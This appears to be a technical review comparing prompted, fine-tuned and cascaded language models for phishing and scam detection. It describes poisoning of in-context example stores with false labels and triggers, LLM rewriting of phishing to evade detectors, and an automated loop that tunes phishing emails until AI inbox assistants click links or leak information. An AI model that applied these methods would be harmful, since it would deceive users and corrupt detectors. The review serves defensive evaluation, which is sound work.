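In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) compared attacks on the text to be classified with attacks on the examples in the prompt. They tested LLaMA-2-7B, without task-specific training, on six language tasks, including judging film reviews. Each prompt contained eight examples, which they either chose at random or retrieved with one of three search methods. The table gives the share of the model's original accuracy that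 each attack removed, averaged over the tasks.

| Attack | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger on the test text | 54% | 50% |
| TextFooler on the test text | 56% | 52% |
| BERT-Attack on the test text | 68% | 60–63% |
| Altered wording in the examples | 24% | 28–31% |
| Swapped labels in the examples | 89% | 89–91% |
| Half the store replaced with irrelevant texts | 4% | 5–6% |

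Retrieval protected the model slightly better when the attacker changed the test text, probably because relevant examples compensate for a misleading word, but it made the model slightly more vulnerable to changes in the examples' wording. Swapping the examples' labels did by far the most damage. On film reviews, it reduced accuracy from about 95% to below 1%, so the model almost always followed the false labels.

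Irrelevant texts did little damage, so filling an example store with them would be a poor attack. The label swap requires more control than most attackers have, because they would have to change the labels on the examples that reach the prompt. Yu and colleagues also found that the swap was less effective against models trained to follow instructions. When they reused attacks designed for smaller models, LLaMA-2-70B lost about six points less than LLaMA-2-13B. All these models are old, and in-context fine-tuning could make a model follow its examples either more or less closely.

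### A single false example

An attacker may need to corrupt only one labelled example. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on two models that classify rows of a table by reading other, labelled rows. They are not language models, but they also learn from examples without retraining. Alparslan chose a target row that the model classified correctly, then replaced one of the labelled rows with a copy of the target that had the wrong label. The experiment covered 30 datasets, with 432 to 2,400 labelled rows in each context.

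One copy with a false label reversed 53% of correct predictions in one model and 65% in the other, and three copies reversed almost all. The same copies with correct labels reversed almost none, so the false labels caused the reversals. Performance on other rows barely changed, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

This attacker needs to know the target email in advance, and a phisher does because they write it. If the store adds messages that users mark as "not spam", the phisher could plant a copy of the email there before sending it to the victims. The search would rank that copy first because it is the closest match. The attack might still fail, since a language model's general knowledge could outweigh one example.

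Retraining on the same data is not necessarily safer. Alparslan trained three conventional classifiers on the poisoned rows. The false copies almost always reversed the predictions of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, but hardly affected a logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. The main difference with an example store is that a false example works as soon as it enters the store, and the attacker may be able to delete it afterwards. Alparslan therefore recommends restricting who can write to the store, recording which examples contributed to each prediction, and checking the examples before each prediction. A search for exact duplicates would catch the copies in this experiment, but a phisher could reword the stored email slightly.

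Checking labels is not enough either, because an attacker can leave them correct and alter the examples instead. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that changes to the examples' wording could mislead models, even on inputs the attacker had not seen, and that using more examples could make the problem worse. He, Xu and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, chose small changes by their effect on a model's internal values and included GPT-4 in their tests. An attacker can also plant a trigger. In a design from *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the attacker adds a distinctive feature to stored examples labelled benign and later to malicious items.

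### Defences that use the examples

The store can also hold examples that help the model resist attack. Yu and colleagues used the three attacks to alter training texts, kept the versions that misled the model and added them to the store with their correct labels. They allowed at most one version of each text in a prompt, because near-duplicates crowded out other examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average loss under the three attacks fell from 88% to 59% with one search method, from 82% to 72% with another and from 74% to 63% with the third. Adversarial training of the weights brought the loss to 60%, so the best version of this defence did about as well with much less computation. Because the test used the same attacks that had produced the stored examples, a new kind of attack might do more damage.

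This defence protects against altered emails, not against false examples. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied false examples in a simpler setting, where models predict a number from labelled examples. A one-layer transformer with simplified attention computes, in essence,

ŷ = (1/M) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ Γ x*)

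where M is the number of examples and Γ is a matrix learned in training. Each example adds one term to the sum, and nothing limits the size of that term. An attacker who controls one label can therefore solve for the value that produces any desired prediction. A phishing label has only two values, so this exact attack isn't available. But the researchers also proved that the attacker can leave the label alone and alter the example's input instead.

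Larger transformers were also vulnerable. With 40 examples in the prompt, altering the input of one was enough to bring an eight-layer model's answer close to the attacker's target, while attacks on labels usually required altering several examples. Adversarial training helped considerably, and models trained against three altered examples also became much more robust against seven. Adding this training after ordinary training worked about as well as using it from the start, which is encouraging for developers who fine-tune an existing model. Longer prompts made the model safer only if the number of altered examples stayed the same, not if it grew in proportion to the prompt.

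Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considered an attacker who alters the item to be classified but not the examples. For an idealised family of two-class tasks, Kumano proved that adversarial training on many tasks can make a simplified transformer robust on new tasks, given only ordinary examples. As the number of examples grows, its error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. A model with ordinary training can't reach that level even with unlimited data. However, the adversarially trained model can be less accurate on unaltered inputs, and it needs more examples to do equally well. The proof also assumes that every example has the correct label, so its guarantee doesn't cover a poisoned store.

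## Pipelines that join a trained filter to a prompted model

In-context fine-tuning combines prompting and training in one model. A developer can also keep them in separate models, usually a small detector trained on labelled emails and a large prompted model. In a cascade, the small model passes some emails to the large one. Alternatively, several models can vote on every email, or a search program can supply the prompted model with evidence.

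### A cascade in numbers

Suppose a mail provider receives 100,000 emails, of which 1% are phishing. A fine-tuned filter with 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 990 phishing emails and 4,950 legitimate ones. Those 5,940 emails go to a large prompted model with 95% recall and a 3% false positive rate. The provider blocks an email only if both models flag it. The table gives the expected results of this rule, and of blocking any email that either model flags, if the two models make their errors independently.

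| Rule | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail blocked | Precision | Emails the large model checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 990 | 4,950 | 17% | 0 |
| Large model alone | 950 | 2,970 | 24% | 100,000 |
| Both must flag | 940.5 | 148.5 | 86% | 5,940 |
| Either may flag | 999.5 | 7,771.5 | 11% | 94,060 |

Requiring both the filter and the prompted model to flag an email catches 94% of the phishing with a precision of about 86%. Compared with the filter alone, the cascade misses about 50 more phishing emails and blocks about 4,800 fewer legitimate ones.

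Real models rarely make independent errors. A genuine renewal notice with a deadline and a link could easily mislead both models. Across all legitimate mail, the large model's 3% false positive rate produces 2,970 false alarms. If a third of these were among the 4,950 emails the filter had also wrongly flagged, the cascade's precision would drop from 86% to 49%. If all of them were, it would drop to 24%, and the filter would add almost nothing to precision.

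Overlap among the missed phishing emails matters much less. The cascade misses any phishing email that either model misses, so overlap slightly reduces the total missed, and recall stays between 94% and 95%. An operator therefore needs to know the large model's false positive rate on emails that the filter has flagged, which a test on ordinary mail doesn't measure.

When blocking requires both flags, an attacker only has to fool one model. If a new way of wording phishing emails halved the filter's recall, the cascade's recall would fall to 47%, however good the large model is, because the large model never receives emails the filter doesn't flag. If either flag were enough to block an email, recall would still be about 97%, but the provider would block thousands of legitimate emails.

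*CLASP* (2025) describes a system for detecting phishing websites in which prompted models examine the address, a screenshot and the page's code in turn. The system classifies a site as phishing as soon as one model flags it, and skips any remaining checks. On a new dataset, its recall was over 40% higher than that of existing commercial products. Stopping early saves little money where phishing is rare, because most sites are legitimate and have to pass every check.

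### Passing on only the doubtful emails

A filter can also decide the clear cases in both directions and pass on the rest. Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, built an email detector of this kind. Its first stage is a random forest that estimates the probability *p* that an email is malicious from the links in it. The system then measures the uncertainty of that estimate as

U = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

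which is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and 1 when *p* is 0.5. If U is at least 0.5, or the email has no links, the email goes to DistilBERT, a small encoder fine-tuned with LoRA. When there are links, the final score is the average of the two models' probabilities.

Berjawi and colleagues also set thresholds of 0.80 and 0.20 on *p*, but these have no effect. U is below 0.5 only when *p* is below about 0.11 or above about 0.89, so the uncertainty rule alone decides which emails go to DistilBERT.

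The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes. The second and third test sets combine malicious emails from 2015 to 2025 with old Enron mail, and neither was used for training.

| System | Mixed test set | Phishing and Enron | Spam and Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link classifier alone | 0.549 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| DistilBERT alone | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Full system | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.944 |

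The full system clearly beats DistilBERT alone, but routing may not be the reason. In the full system, DistilBERT also receives the link classifier's score, and the final average uses that score again. Running both models on every email would show how much the routing raises or lowers accuracy.

The system's recall on phishing fell from 99% for emails from 2017 to 91% for those from 2025. Berjawi and colleagues suggest that recent campaigns use more legitimate-looking domains and more text written with language models. If an attacker places a fake page on a hacked but reputable site, the link might score below 0.11, and the system would then deliver the email without analysing its text.

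Both of those stages are trained models. *AdaptiveLog* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead joins a fine-tuned small model to a prompted large one, using logs from software and network devices. The small model labels each log entry and estimates its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is high, the large model receives the entry along with similar cases that the small model had got wrong. For each of those cases, the large model has already written an explanation of the correct answer and the likely mistake. The cascade cost 73% less in large-model use than sending every entry to the large model, and produced better results. A phishing detector could keep a similar record of its mistakes, although an attacker might try to poison it.

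How much a cascade saves depends on the price of the second model. Ma and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 would cost $60,000 an hour just to read the logs of a large cloud system. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) puts Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at about three cents per 1,000 phishing decisions. At that price, checking all 100,000 emails in the example would cost about $3.25, compared with 19 cents for only the 5,940 that the filter flagged. A small organisation might therefore check everything. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was only 76% accurate in that test, while Jev, a cheaper model that returns a decision and a confidence value, was 80% accurate. A cascade makes more sense when the second model is considerably more accurate than the first. *JEV vs. LLMs* proposes a cascade as a hypothesis for later testing.

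### Votes among models

Trad and Chehab (2024), in *To Ensemble or Not*, tested majority voting with five older prompted models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, PaLM 2 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. The models labelled 1,000 URLs, half of them phishing, with zero, one or two examples in the prompt. GPT-4 reached the highest accuracy, 94.6%, while LLaMA 2 never exceeded 83.0%. A vote of all five models did no better than GPT-4 alone with any of the prompts.

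Trad and Chehab attribute this to the gap between GPT-4 and the other models. When they removed GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, a vote of the remaining three models did better than any of them alone. They conclude that voting works when the models are about equally good.

The majority vote did no better than GPT-4 alone, and unequal accuracy can't fully explain this. If GPT-4 were right 94.6% of the time, each of the other four models were right 83% of the time, and their errors were independent, the vote would be right about 97.6% of the time. So the models must often have been wrong about the same addresses. Adding a model that makes different errors could improve the vote more than adding one that is slightly more accurate. Older networks and language models seem to make different errors on web pages, which is an argument for including a trained filter in the vote.

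Voting among fine-tuned models has also had mixed results, as with the three small models that Lin and colleagues trained. A vote can still make evasion harder if the models have different weaknesses, because an attacker has to mislead a majority of them rather than just one.

### Evidence from a search

A prompted model can also receive retrieved evidence. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, proposed a fraud detector that works in four steps:

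1. The model extracts features from a message, such as its intent, its urgency and the action it requests.
2. A search uses those features to find confirmed scams, company policies and reference documents.
3. A program assembles the results into a structured prompt.
4. The model returns a fraud score and an explanation.

In a preliminary experiment with ChatGPT-4, retrieval cut the false positive rate from 17.2% to 3.5% and the share of missed scams from 7.3% to 5.8%. If 1% of messages were scams, precision would rise from about 5% to 21%, so roughly four of every five alarms would still be false.

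The experiment tested only part of the design. Its searchable store contained scam messages that ChatGPT-4 had labelled with warning signs, but no company policies. The test scams were synthetic, and the paper doesn't report how many messages it used. Published samples from the store include near-duplicates, and many contain the placeholder "[FAKE LINK]". If the test scams were this similar to the stored messages, retrieval would have been unusually easy.

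Chan and Chan also claim that the detector can adapt to new scams without retraining and that retrieval reduces false statements in the model's explanations. They measured neither effect, but they acknowledge that measuring adaptation would require tests on newer scams.

### A counter-scam system with nine tasks

*An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) describes a larger pipeline that Kim, Gim and colleagues designed with the Korean police. One component assesses the situation and passes the case to others that handle prevention, emergency response or investigation. Kim and colleagues divided this work into nine tasks and fine-tuned four models with 1 billion to 10.8 billion weights. They compared these with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, which they prompted without examples. The table gives each group's best score on five of the tasks. A language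 model scored the summaries, and the other figures are accuracy.

| Task | Prompted commercial model | Fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting scam conversations | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Identifying the type of scam message | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Finding the applicable law | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Identifying the legal elements of an offence | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Summarising emergency calls | 0.89 | 0.62 |

According to the abstract, the small models won by over 10% on all the tasks, but in the results section they won only six out of nine. Some of those wins also came from unequal comparisons. On questions about police procedure, for example, the small models had passages retrieved from the police manual and the commercial models did not.

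The models differed far more in false alarms than in accuracy. Of 1,426 harmless conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled 351 as scams and GPT-4o labelled 38, while the two best fine-tuned models labelled four each. The fine-tuned models' training on similar harmless conversations probably explains much of this difference, because the prompts included no examples of ordinary calls to a Korean bank or police station.

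The results support giving different tasks to different models. A trained model could screen conversations, and a prompted one could summarise the emergency calls. But Kim and colleagues scored each task separately, so their experiments don't show how often an early error spoils the later steps. They also present the system as a way to respond faster, but they didn't measure response times.

### The same data, with and without training

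No experiment above compares prompting, fine-tuning and a combination of the two on the same data. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2025) made this comparison for software, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to label code as vulnerable or safe. The examples came from BigVul and PrimeVul, two collections of real code, of which PrimeVul has more reliable labels and fewer duplicates. Half the examples in each test set were vulnerable, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

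| Method | BigVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 39.9% | 51.0% |
| Prompt with six random examples | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| Prompt with six similar examples | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| Brief training on the six similar examples | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| Fine-tuning to write the label | 90.0% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a classification head | 94.9% | 74.0% |
| The same, then brief training on six similar examples | 97.0% | 76.8% |

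The combined method retrieves the six training examples most similar to the code under test and briefly trains the fine-tuned model on them before it classifies the code. This scored two to three points higher than fine-tuning alone. UniXcoder, a fine-tuned model with 125 million weights, reached 94.3% on BigVul and 77.0% on PrimeVul. The much larger Llama did no better than UniXcoder on PrimeVul, the better dataset.

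On PrimeVul, the extra step raised recall from 69% to 85% but raised the false positive rate from 21% to 32%. That would lower precision when vulnerable code is rare. All the figures come from a single split of each dataset, so a difference of two or three points could be partly chance.

Trad and Chehab (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, gave models code known to be vulnerable and asked which of four weaknesses it contained. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 36% with no examples in its prompt and 74% with 20 similar ones. Fine-tuning the same model on 2,000 examples took 48 minutes, cost $36.61 and gave an F1 of 59%. CodeBERT, a much smaller model, reached 91% after 40 minutes of training on one graphics card.

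Part of the benefit of retrieval came from the labels of the retrieved examples. Copying the labels of the most similar example, without using a language model, gave exactly the right set of weaknesses for 41.8% of the code samples. Gemini's rate was 17.4% without examples and 52.6% with 20. Trad and Chehab did not give retrieved examples to the fine-tuned Gemini, so the experiment does not show whether combining retrieval with fine-tuning would work better than either alone.

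Other studies combined prompting and fine-tuning during training. *On the Effectiveness of Instruction-Tuning Local LLMs for Identifying Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that a written instruction combined with learned prompt tokens worked better than either alone. In *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Solution-Oriented Windows Event Log Analysis* (2026), large models generated the training data for small ones, which then considerably outperformed the large models in a major evaluation category.

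### Cost, delay and failure in operation

These experiments mostly measure accuracy on stored data. None of the 18 fraud sources that Gabani reviewed reports the delay or dollar cost of each decision. Gabani searched specifically for moderation systems in operation but did not search as specifically for cost and delay figures in fraud detection, so the review may have missed some.

None of the 18 gives results for calibration either, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match real frequencies. A cascade that routes emails by confidence depends on good calibration. If the filter assigns a 5% probability of phishing to a group of emails of which 20% are phishing, it will deliver them all without a second check.

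Gabani considers pipelines that reserve language models for difficult cases the most defensible choice for now. Yet of the 32 fraud and moderation papers whose system designs the review counted, only three describe a fast component that passes selected cases to a language model or a person. The review recommends reporting how much delay the workflow allows and what share of cases will reach the language model.

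That share can change suddenly. In the cascade at the start of this section, if an unfamiliar kind of legitimate mail raised the filter's false positive rate from 5% to 10%, the large model would have to check 10,890 emails instead of 5,940. An attacker might cause the same overload by sending many borderline emails. The provider would then have to hold mail until the large model caught up or deliver some of it on the filter's verdict alone.

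## Phishing rewritten by language models

An attacker can try to get a phishing email past the first filter in a cascade by having a language model rewrite it while keeping the same request and link. Results in published experiments range from no loss of detection to complete failure, partly because some attacks were much stronger than others.

### What a rewrite removes

A language model might rewrite "URGENT!! You're card expire today, renew now at the link." as "Your card is due for renewal, which you can arrange through the link." The new version keeps the request and the link but removes the all-caps word, the bad grammar and the deadline.

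Suppose a simple detector starts every email at −2 and adds 1.5 for shouting, 1.0 for bad grammar, 0.8 for a deadline and 0.6 for a link. These weights are invented. The original sentence scores 1.9, which the function σ converts to an 87% probability of phishing. The rewritten one scores −1.4, or 20%. Giving links more weight would catch the rewrite, but it would also flag the library's genuine reminder.

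*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* compared phishing with legitimate mail by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the numerical representations of two texts point in the same direction. Phishing written by language models was closer to legitimate mail than older phishing was. A detector might still catch it from the few words that carry the request, since those words may hardly affect the similarity of the whole text.

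The *SoK* survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues found a similar change in persuasion. It scored emails for pairs of principles such as authority and liking. All 21 pairs scored higher in phishing than in legitimate mail when people wrote the text, but only two did, and only slightly, when language models wrote it. The models had made both phishing and legitimate mail more persuasive. A detector that relies on a persuasive tone may therefore miss phishing and flag harmless mail that a model has polished.

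### Ten detectors, tested as released

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested five detectors from academic research and five that they class as industrial. The industrial group includes the open-source spam filters Rspamd and SpamAssassin but no large mail provider's own filter. The researchers ran every detector as released, without training it on the test emails or adapting it to them.

They compared the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four kinds of result:

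MCC = (caught × passed − false alarms × missed) / √[(caught + false alarms) × (caught + missed) × (passed + false alarms) × (passed + missed)]

Here "passed" means legitimate emails that the detector correctly lets through. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. The earlier example of 1,000 emails, with 90 phishing emails caught, 10 missed and 45 false alarms, has an MCC of 0.75. A detector that flags nothing makes the denominator zero, so it is usually given a score of 0.

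Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on text written by language models than on text written by people. SecureNet, which had the highest score on human-written text, fell from 0.779 to 0.528. It caught 67% of the phishing emails, down from 83%, and its false positive rate rose from 5% to 12%. The tenth detector, Phishing Email Agent, rose from 0.217 to 0.275. The two groups of emails came from different collections, so who wrote them may not account for the whole difference.

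Some of the detectors were also given unfamiliar kinds of input. *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023) introduced ScamLLM, which was trained on labelled prompts to stop chatbots from writing scams, so it learned to recognise requests for phishing rather than phishing emails. PiMRef, which checks emails against a knowledge base, caught only 4% of human-written phishing in this test and under 2% of the rest.

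Most of the tests used only the message text. When Chen, Wu and colleagues added headers, recall on phishing written by language models rose by more than 20 percentage points for four detectors, including ScamLLM and SpamAssassin, but barely improved for PiMRef. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so the headers may have increased those too.

The survey compared phishing emails caught by both SecureNet and PhishingV3, an industrial detector, with those caught only by SecureNet. The emails that PhishingV3 missed were less likely to contain urgent wording, by 23 to 41 points depending on the model that wrote them. They also contained fewer references to logging in and fewer requests to submit information. A conversational style made no significant difference. PhishingV3 therefore seems to depend on explicit demands, which a rewrite can soften without removing the request.

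### Synonyms, fixed rules and free rewriting

The survey includes three kinds of rewriting. One replaces words with synonyms, another applies a fixed series of rules, and the third lets a language model write new versions with few restrictions. The card notice shows the difference:

| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Original | URGENT!! You're card expire today, renew now at the link. |
| Synonyms | PRESSING!! You're card lapse today, extend now at the link. |
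| Fixed rules | Urgent: your card expires today. Renew it now at the link. |
| Free rewriting | Your card is due for renewal, which you can arrange through the link. |

The next table gives each detector's MCC on two of the resulting test sets.

| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.165 | 0.005 |
| T5-Phishing | −0.071 | −0.105 |
| PiMRef | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| ScamLLM | 0.570 | 0.012 |
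| SecureNet | 0.736 | 0.456 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.240 | 0.157 |
| Rspamd | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| SpamScanner | 0.078 | 0.115 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.226 | 0.418 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.656 | 0.455 |

ScamLLM dropped from a moderate score to the level of guessing, and SecureNet, which scored 0.891 with fixed rules, lost more than a third of its score. Four of the ten detectors did better on free rewriting than on synonyms, and the survey's averages show that missed phishing was not the main reason for the lower scores. Both findings count against the conclusion, in one version of the survey, that the risk of evasion grows with the freedom given to the rewriting model.

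| Test emails | Phishing caught, academic | Legitimate mail flagged, academic | Phishing caught, industrial | Legitimate mail flagged, industrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 61% | 23% | 21% | 3% |
| Fixed rules | 65% | 22% | 25% | 4% |
| Synonyms | 50% | 22% | 9% | 3% |
| Free rewriting | 51% | 43% | 25% | 7% |

The industrial averages match the survey's individual results only if they exclude PhishingV3, the best industrial detector. The academic detectors caught about the same share of phishing after free rewriting as after synonym replacement, but their false positive rate almost doubled. Synonym replacement evaded the industrial detectors better than free rewriting did.

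A detector normally gives the same email the same verdict each time, so the jump in false alarms means that the free-rewriting set contained different legitimate emails. The set appears to come from PhishFuzzer, a collection by Toth and colleagues in which language models rewrote legitimate mail and spam as well as phishing. If Chen, Wu and colleagues counted the spam as legitimate, some of the false alarms were advertisements and other junk. ScamLLM's score did drop, but that isn't good evidence that free rewriting hides phishing better than swapping synonyms does.

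### The model that writes the email

Chen, Wu and colleagues also gave six language models the same workflow for producing phishing. The table shows the MCC of SecureNet and PhishingV3 on each model's output, along with averages for the five academic detectors.

| Model that wrote the emails | SecureNet, MCC | PhishingV3, MCC | Phishing caught, academic | Legitimate mail flagged, academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
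| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 0.196 | 0.048 | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.345 | 0.497 | 56% | 24% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.250 | 0.474 | 60% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.190 | 0.499 | 69% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.642 | 0.474 | 51% | 25% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.641 | 0.486 | 52% | 27% |

A detector that performs well on one model's phishing may fail on another's. T5-Phishing did best on GPT-5.4's emails, with an MCC of 0.408, but did worse than guessing on those from DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral. PhishingV3 had trouble only with DeepSeek's emails. SecureNet did about equally badly on emails from DeepSeek and Claude, but the averages for the academic detectors suggest different reasons. On average, these detectors missed most of DeepSeek's phishing, while they caught most of Claude's but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate mail tested with it.

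The emails that detectors missed most often were not necessarily the most convincing. DeepSeek's came from a small model, and the benchmark didn't test whether the emails would persuade anyone. Some of the test texts may not be finished emails. The survey lists "entice them" among the phrases typical of missed phishing, which sounds more like a model's planning notes than a message to a victim.

### Prompted models and rephrased emails

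Prompted models lost much less in a test by Hasan and colleagues. The researchers started with 200 phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all labelled correctly. GPT-4o then rephrased each email once in professional language with better grammar, keeping its meaning and all its requests. The researchers removed refusals and corrupted outputs, which left 189 emails.

| Model | Rephrased phishing missed | Attack success rate |
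|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 189 | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 of 189 | 12.7% |
| Grok-3 | 0 of 189 | 0% |

All three models had caught the original emails, so the misses can mostly be attributed to the rephrasing. A little of the difference may be chance, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.5% rather than 100% when retested on the originals. The selection also left out every email that had already fooled any of the models, so the overall share of phishing that gets through after rephrasing would probably be higher than these figures.

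The attack was also mild. GPT-4o rewrote each email once without seeing the detectors' verdicts, so it couldn't keep only the wording that evaded them. Its instructions focused on grammar and professional style and required it to keep the meaning exactly the same. An attacker could soften the threat, change the pretext or move the request to a less prominent place.

Grok-3, which had a perfect result on rephrased phishing, wrongly flagged 24.1% of legitimate emails in a separate test on ordinary English mail. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which missed the most rephrased phishing, wrongly flagged 2.4%. Part of the difference in how much rephrased phishing the models caught may therefore come from how readily they call any email phishing, rather than how well they recognize a rewrite. The three models ranked in yet another order when tested on planted instructions.

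### False alarms on translated mail

In the same separate test, Hasan and colleagues translated 170 legitimate emails and nine phishing emails from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The table gives the share of legitimate emails that each model flagged.

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
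| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

None of the models caught fewer phishing emails in another language than in English, although the paper describes translation as an attack. GPT-4o caught eight of nine in English, Bangla and Chinese, and all nine in Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 caught eight in English and all nine in each translation. Nine emails are too few to rule out a moderate loss of recall, but translation clearly harmed legitimate senders. In Bangla, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 52 harmless emails along with the nine phishing emails, so only about 15% of its alarms were correct.

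Machine translation may have contributed to this by making ordinary messages sound unnatural. A test with legitimate emails originally written in Bangla would show how much of the problem comes from the language itself. Until then, an operator with multilingual users has reason to measure false alarms separately for each language.

The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10–40%, but its tables don't support that range. The highest rate for any attack is 12.7%, for rephrased emails. Only the false positive rates on translated mail reach 40%.

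### Whether prompting is the safer choice

Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the prompted models on rephrased emails, still caught 87%. The academic detectors caught only about half of the emails altered by synonyms or free rewriting. This difference does not show that prompting withstands rewriting better than training does, because Hasan and colleagues chose emails that their models had already caught, while the academic detectors missed 39% even of phishing written by people.

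Measuring each detector's loss against its own starting point is fairer, though still rough. SecureNet's recall was about 20% lower, in relative terms, on phishing written by language models than on phishing written by people. The drop was about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4% for GPT-4o. The gap between the best trained detector and the worst prompted model is much smaller on this measure. SecureNet was also tested on emails from many sources without adaptation, whereas an operator would normally train a detector on mail like its own.

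An earlier study by Afane and colleagues (2024), as reported by Toth and colleagues, found that rephrasing phishing emails with language models substantially lowered the accuracy of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and simple trained classifiers. This supports the view that rewriting defeats filters built around fixed clues, but it doesn't show how a recently fine-tuned language model would compare with a prompted one.

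PhishFuzzer is a harder test of prompted models than a single rephrasing of each email. Toth and colleagues started with 3,300 emails and had a language model write six variants of each, in three lengths and with either well-known or invented organisations. They prompted Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro to classify all 23,100 messages as phishing, spam or valid. Gemini's accuracy was up to two points higher on the variants than on the originals, while Qwen's was lower.

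About a third of the messages were phishing. Given only the subject and body, Gemini labelled 33 phishing messages valid, and Qwen labelled 1,190 valid, roughly one in six. Qwen labelled the original and all six variants valid for 43 phishing emails, so its failures did not always depend on a particular choice of words. But it raised fewer false alarms, labelling 29 valid emails as phishing, compared with 398 for Gemini.

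Adding the sender, links and attachment names reduced the number of phishing messages missed to 882 for Qwen and 13 for Gemini. Gemini's false alarms on valid mail fell to 215. But a language model had invented many of these details, following a rule that phishing variants must use deceptive or made-up domains. A real attacker could use a hacked account or a reputable website, and these details would then help less.

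If the survey's free-rewriting set comes from PhishFuzzer, this is the closest thing to a shared test. Gemini did far better on it than the academic detectors, which caught 51% on average. This favours a strong prompted model over trained detectors applied to unfamiliar mail, but Qwen missed many phishing emails, so prompting alone is not enough. Neither experiment tested a detector fine-tuned on PhishFuzzer, and Toth and colleagues recommend testing fine-tuned encoders next. The variants were not written to evade detection, so the results measure tolerance of varied wording more than resistance to an attacker.

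### Emails tuned against newer models

An attacker who learns from each verdict can do considerably better. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested six newer models as inbox assistants, which choose what to do with an email and can draft a reply. All six handled every phishing email from the older public collections safely. The researchers then tuned new phishing emails against each model in a loop:

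1. Claude Opus 4.8 proposes one edit to the instructions for writing the emails, based on how the target model handled earlier ones.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a sample from the edited instructions, and Opus 4.8 rejects the edit if the emails are unrealistic.
3. Sonnet 4.6 writes a fresh batch of about 20 emails, roughly half of them harmless, and the target model decides how to handle each one.
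4. A program keeps the edit if the target model did worse than before, and the loop starts again.

The emails were newly written rather than rewritten from existing phishing, and they used invented companies and fake passwords. The rules excluded text that tries to override the assistant's instructions. In the table, "detected" means the model reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from the phishing email. "Complied" means it chose to click a link or give out information, or drafted an unsafe reply.

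| Model | Detected before tuning | Detected after tuning | Complied after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from about 12 phishing emails, so one email changes it by about eight points. The results after tuning also come from the most successful of 25 rounds, which makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it would on a new batch. But Qwen3.7-Plus went from missing about one email in 12 to missing all of them, a change far too large to be due only to a lucky batch.

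The loop found no weakness in Gemini-3.5-Flash when it targeted the model directly, but Gemini was less secure than its row suggests because it detected only 64% of the emails tuned against Qwen3.7-Plus. Claude Sonnet 5 detected every email in all six sets, the best result in the experiment, but a longer search or a better attacking model might find emails it misses.

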